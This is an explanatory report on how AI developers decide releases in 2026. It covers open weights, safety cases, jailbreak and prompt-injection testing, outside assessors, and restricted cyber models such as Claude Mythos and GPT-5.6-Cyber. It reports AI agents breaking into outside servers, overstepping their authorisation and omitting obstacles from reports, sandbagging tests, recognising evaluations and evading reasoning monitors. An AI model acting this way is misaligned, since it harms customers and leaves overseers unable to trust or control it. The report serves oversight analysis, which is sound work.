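China, whose companies publish the most popular open models, has begun to move toward restricting model exports. Draft export controls announced in October could cover models with two trillion or more parameters (weights), but would not affect access through apps and APIs (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above that threshold. Foreign companies that rely on Chinese developers for their next model may therefore be unable to get its weights, although they would keep the weights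 they already have.

### Which benefits need published weights?

Critics of open release reply that developers could provide many of its benefits through vetted access. NTIA notes, for instance, that developers could give researchers the weights after a check without releasing them to the public. The table shows how this reply applies to each benefit.

| Benefit | What a developer could offer without publishing | What only publication provides |
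|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Deep access for outside testers who are free to publish their results | Testers the developer would never have chosen |
| Research on a model's internals | Weights for approved laboratories | Work by students and small teams without approval |
| Repeating old experiments | A promise to keep old versions running | Copies that survive a broken promise |
| Private or offline use | Installation on a customer's own machines under contract | Use by people who cannot get or afford a contract |
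| Lower prices | Licences for several competing hosts | A market any host can enter |
| Help in an emergency | Approval of defenders in advance | A model that nobody can refuse or withdraw |
| Less power in a few companies | Public rules and a right of appeal | Use and modification without the developer's consent |

Vetted access can provide much of the scientific and defensive value of a release, if developers offer it. Hugging Face was an obvious candidate for approval but was not in OpenAI's programme when it needed help. Giving weights to many laboratories or customers also brings back the risk that they will leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did.

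Vetted access leaves users dependent on the people who vet them. A developer cannot take back a published model, so scientists and criminals can both rely on it for years. No safeguard or licence can give scientists this permanence without also giving it to criminals, so the developer has to decide for each model whether the benefit to scientists justifies the help to criminals.

Publishing a somewhat older model can make that choice easier. Defenders and researchers get permanent copies, while the strongest abilities stay under the developer's control for longer. AI Frontiers objects that everyone else would then always have inferior tools. How much they lose depends on how far the published model lags behind the newest one, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts at only several months. That lag may matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers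 have a newer model, though little to a translator.

American companies release open models when it suits them, so customers cannot plan around the next one. The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories commit to releasing capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In exchange, the laboratories would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. Tern's users would know roughly how long they had to wait, but the schedule could also pressure evaluators to pass a model that was not ready.

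## What must be ready before a hosted model opens to the public?

Suppose Tern's developer decides to keep the weights on its own servers and let anyone with an email address use the model. Some harm would remain even if the developer later withdrew the model, so it has to find out beforehand how much damage Tern could do and whether the safeguards would prevent it. It also needs a way to shut off access quickly if the safeguards fail.

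The work has nine steps, which overlap in practice. The first few are easiest before the last large training run, while the developer can still change its plans. The right-hand column lists suggested people who should be able to delay Tern's launch at each step.

| Step | What it produces | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threats | A list of people who might do harm with Tern, and of harm Tern might do by itself | The head of safety, if the list omits an obvious threat |
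| Measure dangerous abilities with safeguards off | A report on what Tern can do at its most capable | The testers, if they need more time |
| Compare the results with thresholds | A rating for each kind of danger | An internal review group, which can insist on the higher rating |
| Test the safeguards | A record of the attacks that got through and the honest requests that did not | The review group |
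| Test behaviour in agent tasks | Rates of unauthorised actions and misleading reports | The head of safety |
| Write the safety case | An argument that the launch is safe enough, with its evidence and assumptions | Senior management and the board |
| Bring in outside testers | Findings that the developer did not write | Nobody outside the company, unless a law or contract gives testers a veto |
| Fix the conditions for stopping | A list of events that trigger a pause | Staff on duty, who can then act without asking |
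| Rehearse rollback and incident response | A measured stopping time and a list of what went wrong | The engineers, if the rehearsal fails |

### Threats, abilities and thresholds

"Tern could help hackers" is too vague to test. More useful entries on the list would be a criminal with no programming skill asking Tern for a program that locks up a hospital's files, or a skilled gang using Tern to search for software flaws ten times faster. Tern might also break into a stranger's server to finish an honest customer's task, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Filters that look for criminal requests would miss this because the customer's request would be legitimate.

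Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI used these criteria to choose biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Requiring measurability is practical, but it means that a danger nobody can measure triggers no requirement, however severe. OpenAI put sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, on a separate list of abilities it was still developing tests for.

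Testers then measure what Tern can do without its refusals and filters. With those safeguards on, a model that refuses to write an attack program gets the same zero score as one that can't write it. Testers should also give Tern good tools and several attempts at each task, because a determined criminal would. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies share the intention not to underestimate a model's full abilities. The developer has to finish a secure sandbox before this step, because the July break-in showed that an unguarded model needs one.

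The scores are of little use until the developer compares them with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards or stops a release. The developer has to set the threshold before seeing the scores. Otherwise, people who want to launch can find a reason to set it just above the model's score. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones.

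When a result is near the threshold, more testing takes time and may not settle the matter. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, so it applied the stricter rules and expanded its testing of the safeguards. If a model were treated as safe until someone proved otherwise, developers would benefit from testing slowly.

### How three companies tie thresholds to release

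At OpenAI, a model's rating determines which safeguards the company must have in place before launching it. Staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reads both and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice.

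OpenAI can release a model even if it is rated Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch of GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, on 3 September, two days after the company confirmed the rating. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The newer rule lets OpenAI release far more capable models, and the public depends much more on the safeguards working.

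ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but objected that it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. This is a serious gap. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a filter that stops 95% of attacks on Tern does so.

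Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally matched each threshold to an AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards that the company had to have in place before release. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons such as biological ones. In version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt on its own whenever safeguards fell behind, arguing that doing so would let less careful developers set the pace. It now relies more on regular risk reports and its own published safety goals.

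Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company develops safeguards and writes a safety case, which an internal governance body must approve before general release. That version also extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

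In all three cases the company makes the final decision, but outsiders can at least check what it has promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the organisation SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and who is responsible. The researchers assessed only the documents, so a company with an excellent framework could still ignore it when launching a model.

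### If a rival releases first

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune described this as meaning that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

The text is narrower than that description suggests. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that real-world risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

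The clause has some logic, because if criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model, refusing the same requests to Tern's customers prevents less harm than it used to. OpenAI also has to wait until the rival has released its system, so it cannot rely on a forecast that may suit its plans. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and several companies with similar clauses could lower their standards in turn, each adding only a little to the risk the others had created.

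It is unclear whether the clause still stands. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework and extend its approach beyond it, but did not mention the clause. The company was still using the framework's thresholds when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The clause's best feature is that it requires a public acknowledgement, which would make any use of the clause visible.

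### Testing the safeguards

Once the developer knows what Tern can do without safeguards, it restores them and pays people to attack them. One kind of attack, a jailbreak, is a request designed to get a model to do something it normally refuses. Another, a prompt injection, is an instruction hidden in a web page or file for a model to read and obey. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's launch, covers both. It reports jailbreak tests that use a fixed collection of requests and others that use longer conversations. The fixed collection makes models easy to compare, but it doesn't capture how real attackers change their approach when the first one fails.

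New models can be less resistant to jailbreaks than old ones. OpenAI found that this was true of GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, and responded by changing which high-risk requests the two models refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this only partly reversed the decline. A developer therefore has to repeat its jailbreak tests for each version, even if it has barely changed the safeguards.

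The tests should also count the honest requests that the filters block, because a high catch rate alone can make a filter look nearly perfect. Suppose people send Tern a million requests, of which 100 come from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests would stop 99 of the 100 attacks. It would also block 9,999 honest requests, about a hundred for every attack it stopped. Some of those requests might come from a company during an emergency, as Hugging Face's did in July.

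### Testing how an agent behaves

A filter is little help if Tern causes trouble while doing what an honest customer asked, so the developer has to give Tern long, realistic tasks and see what it does when something goes wrong.

The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews of its actions, whether it deceives users about its code, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. Other tests look for unplanned communication with other agents. OpenAI also simulated deployment, using its employees' traffic with the coding agent Codex, to forecast how often the model would misbehave in real use. Real traffic is better evidence than invented tests, although OpenAI's engineers may give an agent different work than users in other professions would.

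Honest reporting matters because few customers read the full record of an agent's work. If Tern spends six hours repairing a bank's software and its summary doesn't mention that one repair failed, the bank may switch the faulty software back on. An unauthorised action is also much harder to put right if the agent doesn't report it.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users what it had done (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

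Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. It also explained its own actions less reliably than earlier models did, which Engadget describes as a higher level of deception in internal tests.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose a customer asks an agent to update a sales report, but the database password has expired. A lazy agent stops at once, even though the customer's instructions include the new password, while an overly persistent agent searches a colleague's files for another one. Training that rewards only finished reports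 would stop the agent from giving up too early, but it would also encourage the agent to search files it wasn't asked to use.

The delay came at a convenient moment for OpenAI. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and the company had just paused training after another agent got onto the internet. But OpenAI also gave up a planned launch while competing closely with Anthropic, which is good evidence that someone inside the company had the authority to delay a release.

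Outsiders know less about how large the faults were. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

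OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the faults, reuse the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and train it with rewards for the correct behaviour. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the underlying problem.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the launch came just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to thezvi's quotations from the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this called "Blocker Deception".

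OpenAI released a model that was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in part of honest reporting, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. The fault may have been much milder than in GPT-6.1, but the comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show how much reporting improved over the seven weeks. A stated limit, such as a maximum rate of misleading reports, would have let outsiders judge both decisions by the same standard.

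### What a clean test leaves open

One successful attack proves that a model can be dangerous, but a dangerous model can also complete thousands of runs without doing harm. If Tern broke into outside systems once in 47,000 runs, the rate that Anthropic found in July, a developer that watched 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of seeing no break-in, and one that watched 10,000 would have an 81% chance. At that rate, if customers gave Tern a million jobs a day, it would break into about 21 organisations daily.

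As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent runs produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that Tern's rate was below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without a failure. The test tasks would also have to resemble customers' tasks, but Tern has no customers yet. According to Baronchelli's research, when agents work in groups, the size of the group can change the outcome, so testing each agent alone may not predict it.

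Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Suppose Tern recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the cases it thinks are real. Testers would measure a failure rate of 1%, when the rate for customers would be 10%.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained two models to reason about a rule against covert behaviour. In one of them, o3, covert behaviour fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%, but OpenAI cautioned that better recognition of tests might have influenced the result. The GPT-6.2 card reports that the newest Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Both changes make good scores weaker evidence.

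Tests of ability are less reliable too, because a model that holds back looks less dangerous than it is. Outside testers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra detected the tests and held back. That would explain the disagreement, but it would also be explained more simply if the testers measured different skills, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

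Deadlines make this worse. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some OpenAI employees thought they had too little time to test properly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. In November 2026, OpenAI said stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, but the pressure remains. If Tern's launch date has already been advertised, the last tests to finish, usually the long agent tasks, are the easiest to shorten.

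### The safety case

A safety case has to address these weaknesses openly and explain why the results together show that the model is safe, which a table of good scores does not do. For Tern, the central claim might be that public access to the hosted model, without a network connection, will not enable an unskilled criminal to attack a hospital. Narrower claims about refusals, filters and account monitoring would support it, each listed with its evidence and the discovery that would prove it false.

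Writing the argument down exposes assumptions that a table leaves out. Suppose 10% of attackers' requests get past Tern's refusals, 5% get past the filter and 20% escape account monitoring. If the three safeguards fail independently, 0.1% of attacks succeed. But if any trick that gets past the refusals also gets past the filter, the success rate is 2%, twenty times as high. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that others can help when one fails, so a reviewer of its safety cases should ask what could defeat two layers at once.

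The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so someone else should be assigned to attack it. That reviewer should look for errors like the one in OpenAI's September incident, where the safety case was wrong about the network. A reviewer with a free day and permission to test the network would have helped more than another chapter of argument.

### Outside testers

Most outside testers get a model for some weeks before launch and report what it can do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to have government agencies and independent organisations test Astra's hacking ability before deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo contributed alignment tests to the GPT-6 Astra card. Such testers can discover that a model is dangerous, but they rarely see whether the company ignored a warning from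 its own staff.

Embedded assessors work inside the company and can examine its records and systems as well as its models. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its AI monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents, spoke to some technical staff and used computers that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

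Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Sam Altman had promised employee-like access at OpenAI on 12 September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations.

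| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
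| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much publication rights affect what an evaluator can report. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a clear improvement on the summer pilot. However, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

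Critics thought the arrangement fell well short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. None of the groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

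OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, but Anthropic had given METR wider access a month earlier.

The restrictions on access to staff and Slack matter more than they may seem to. Before the Hugging Face break-in, two teams at OpenAI each saw part of the problem. Someone who could read both teams' messages might have connected the two parts, which an assessor who received only models and test results would probably have missed.

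thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the break-in, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed study was narrower than METR's proposal. The closest thing to a check on releases is a possible second study by Transluce in early 2027, about eight weeks long, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

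Three safety researchers also criticised the terms, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, described auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, reportedly over how they shared information during outside safety work, so they have a personal stake in the argument. Their dismissal could also make current employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor, whatever the written terms permit.

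### Deciding in advance when to stop

Tern's developer should write down before launch what would make it withdraw the model or remove one of its abilities. For example, it might switch off all network tools at once if a break-in at an outside organisation is confirmed. If a jailbreak works reliably across many accounts, it might restrict hacking questions until the engineers have fixed the filter. Managers will find it much easier to follow such a rule than to invent one after the launch, when customers are paying and journalists are calling.

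In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a useful rule of this kind for its research. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't have to prove the danger is real before pausing.

The rule was sound, but the confusion over September's run shows that the people who had to apply it needed practice.

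A rehearsal could start with a false report to Tern's night staff that the model is attacking a customer's supplier. The staff would have to find the account, stop its jobs, preserve the records and work out whom to warn. They would also have to move other customers to an older model, so that model must still be running and compatible with the current filters. If two hundred hospitals depend on Tern, a few should take part, because a fallback that has never handled a hospital's work may fail when it is needed.

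The developer should time each part separately. OpenAI's Control Room already stops a model in under a minute, so a faster switch would save less than a minute. If Tern's staff take 20 minutes to notice the alert and another 40 to find someone with authority to act, the developer can save most of that hour by giving that authority to the person on duty.

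## Who should get a restricted model first, and what does the head start achieve?

If Tern's filters keep failing their tests, its developer can give the model to a few users first, such as the twenty banks, instead of launching it anyway or withholding it entirely. The aim is to let those users repair their software before thieves get an equally capable model. This head start begins with the first restricted use and lasts until the same capability is generally available without safeguards, whether from Tern's developer or a competitor.

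### From smaller models to chosen users

OpenAI set the pattern for staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI (2024) recalled being unsure at the time whether criminals would find it useful, for example to write phishing emails. In February the company published the weights of the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

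*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. It also covers OpenAI's work with outside partners. According to Synced (2019), OpenAI found that people thought GPT-2's writing was convincing, that the model could be fine-tuned for misuse, and that machine-written text was hard to detect. Although these findings were worrying, OpenAI had seen no significant misuse of the smaller versions, so it published the largest.

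In August OpenAI had warned that it might cancel the final release because of a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI went ahead, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

OpenAI could cancel the next step but could not reverse any it had already taken. The method also relied on the dangers of a large model showing up first in a small one. Suppose a small Tern can find flaws but cannot write working attacks. It might circulate for six months without causing trouble, but that would be poor evidence about the full Tern, which can do both.

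When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and gradually widened access to an API. Since then, people have used "staged release" for almost any gradual launch, such as starting with a few users, withholding fine-tuning, or loosening strict filters over time. Anthropic described its June 2026 rollout of Claude Fable 5 to subscribers as happening in stages, though the reason was a shortage of computing capacity. The term is informative only if the developer also says what it is withholding, from whom, and what would have to happen before the next stage.

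### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance.

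One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

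Anthropic held the model back because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous output, and it expected other developers to reach the same level soon. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to scan their own and open-source code and to test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

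About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined Project Glasswing in June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The test for admission, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic and, in most cases, could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

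### How big was the jump?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic's announcement had treated as one. Finding a flaw means spotting the faulty line of code. Exploiting it means working out exactly what to send to the program so that the fault gives an attacker control.

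Epoch combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into a single index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time.

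The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also provided a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

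Schneier may therefore be right about finding flaws, but Epoch's index is strong evidence against dismissing the whole restricted release as publicity. Exploiting flaws is also the skill that makes a thief dangerous, so there is still a case for restricting the model. Compared with older models, it mostly gave defenders fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws were serious. A company outside Glasswing could have found many of its own flaws with models already on sale.

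### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

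Mozilla could fix Firefox because it owns the browser. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers, and repairs to those projects went much more slowly. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it found (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first figures.

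| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixes that Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three a day. The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number still unfixed rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

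Human labor limits how quickly flaws can be checked and fixed. Six outside security firms check some of the candidates by reproducing each flaw, judging whether it is real and writing it up. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers by this route. It sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without the same independent check. Maintainers then have to write a fix that breaks nothing else. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

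The count of fixes may be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. On the other hand, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed ledger in early September and found 421 fixes in one and 202 in the other. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, so some of the unrepaired flaws are less alarming than the totals suggest.

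Schneier also complains that outsiders cannot inspect most of the flaws. Anthropic has a decent reason for the secrecy, because a detailed list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. It instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so anyone can later check that the details have not changed. This makes it harder to invent findings after the event, but outsiders cannot use the fingerprint to judge today whether a finding matters.

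Companies working on their own code patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers did, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, customers of a tool built on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers patched less than a third as many in over five months, using findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

Anthropic chose organisations by how much damage an attack on them could do, which is sensible, but the organisation also has to be able to change the code. A hospital that runs other people's software can only report a flaw and wait for the supplier, which can repair it for every hospital at once. So the early places should go to suppliers and maintainers, along with money for people to check reports and write repairs. Anthropic's first package was $100 million in model use and $4 million in cash, and the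 cash better addressed the shortage of people to do this work. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, again in credits, to help open-source developers fix flaws. Credits can help, since the model can also draft patches, but a volunteer still has to review them.

### One model with different permissions

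A developer can invite 50 organisations by telephone, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands will eventually need the strongest tools. To serve that many, it needs trusted access, in which users apply and the developer checks their identity and purpose.

The split between Fable and Mythos made this possible. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows that Anthropic managed this by making the safeguards less precise. The filters sent most biology and chemistry questions, and many cybersecurity questions, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them, but a biologist would have triggered them constantly.

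People in a prize scheme spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the filters and found no universal jailbreak, which is a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards. AISI made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests, which is a drawback for customers with confidential data.

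Anthropic gave Glasswing members access to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted. It planned a separate arrangement for biologists, with the biology filters off and the cybersecurity filters on, since a cancer researcher doesn't need a program for attacking computers. A developer can therefore trust a user with some capabilities and not others.

OpenAI had taken a broader approach from the start. In April, when about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI opened a less restricted model to security professionals who could verify their identity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber and two levels of access, which the company introduced on 10 August. Daybreak Blue users get the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters around it,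 while Daybreak Red users get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often and to be better at some kinds of attack.

Retraining a model made far more difference than removing its filters. OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or linking several flaws into one attack. Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters and only 2.0% without them, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the retrained model, completed 95.0%.

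One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a Mac program that gets past password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can give someone access to another person's accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester with the owner's permission might need such a program, but a thief could use the same one. Once a model no longer refuses these requests, the main protection is knowing who is asking. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's framework covers what a model can do but not who gets to use it. GPT-5.6-Cyber received the same High rating as Sol, although it would carry out dozens of times as many of these requests.

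### How users are vetted

In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what each level permits and what applicants must show.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious code, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Two days |
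| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on the user's own systems, writing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of real security work, such as an accreditation or credit for finding a flaw | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government | None |

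Extortion, election interference and physical damage are prohibited in every tier. Users need separate approval to use the model for clients, and the clients may not operate it themselves.

These are serious checks, but they show more about who an applicant is than about what it intends to do. Anthropic also relies on organisations to declare that they have certain protections, including background checks on staff in the upper tiers. If one of Tern's banks makes that declaration carelessly, even its least trustworthy employee gets the model.

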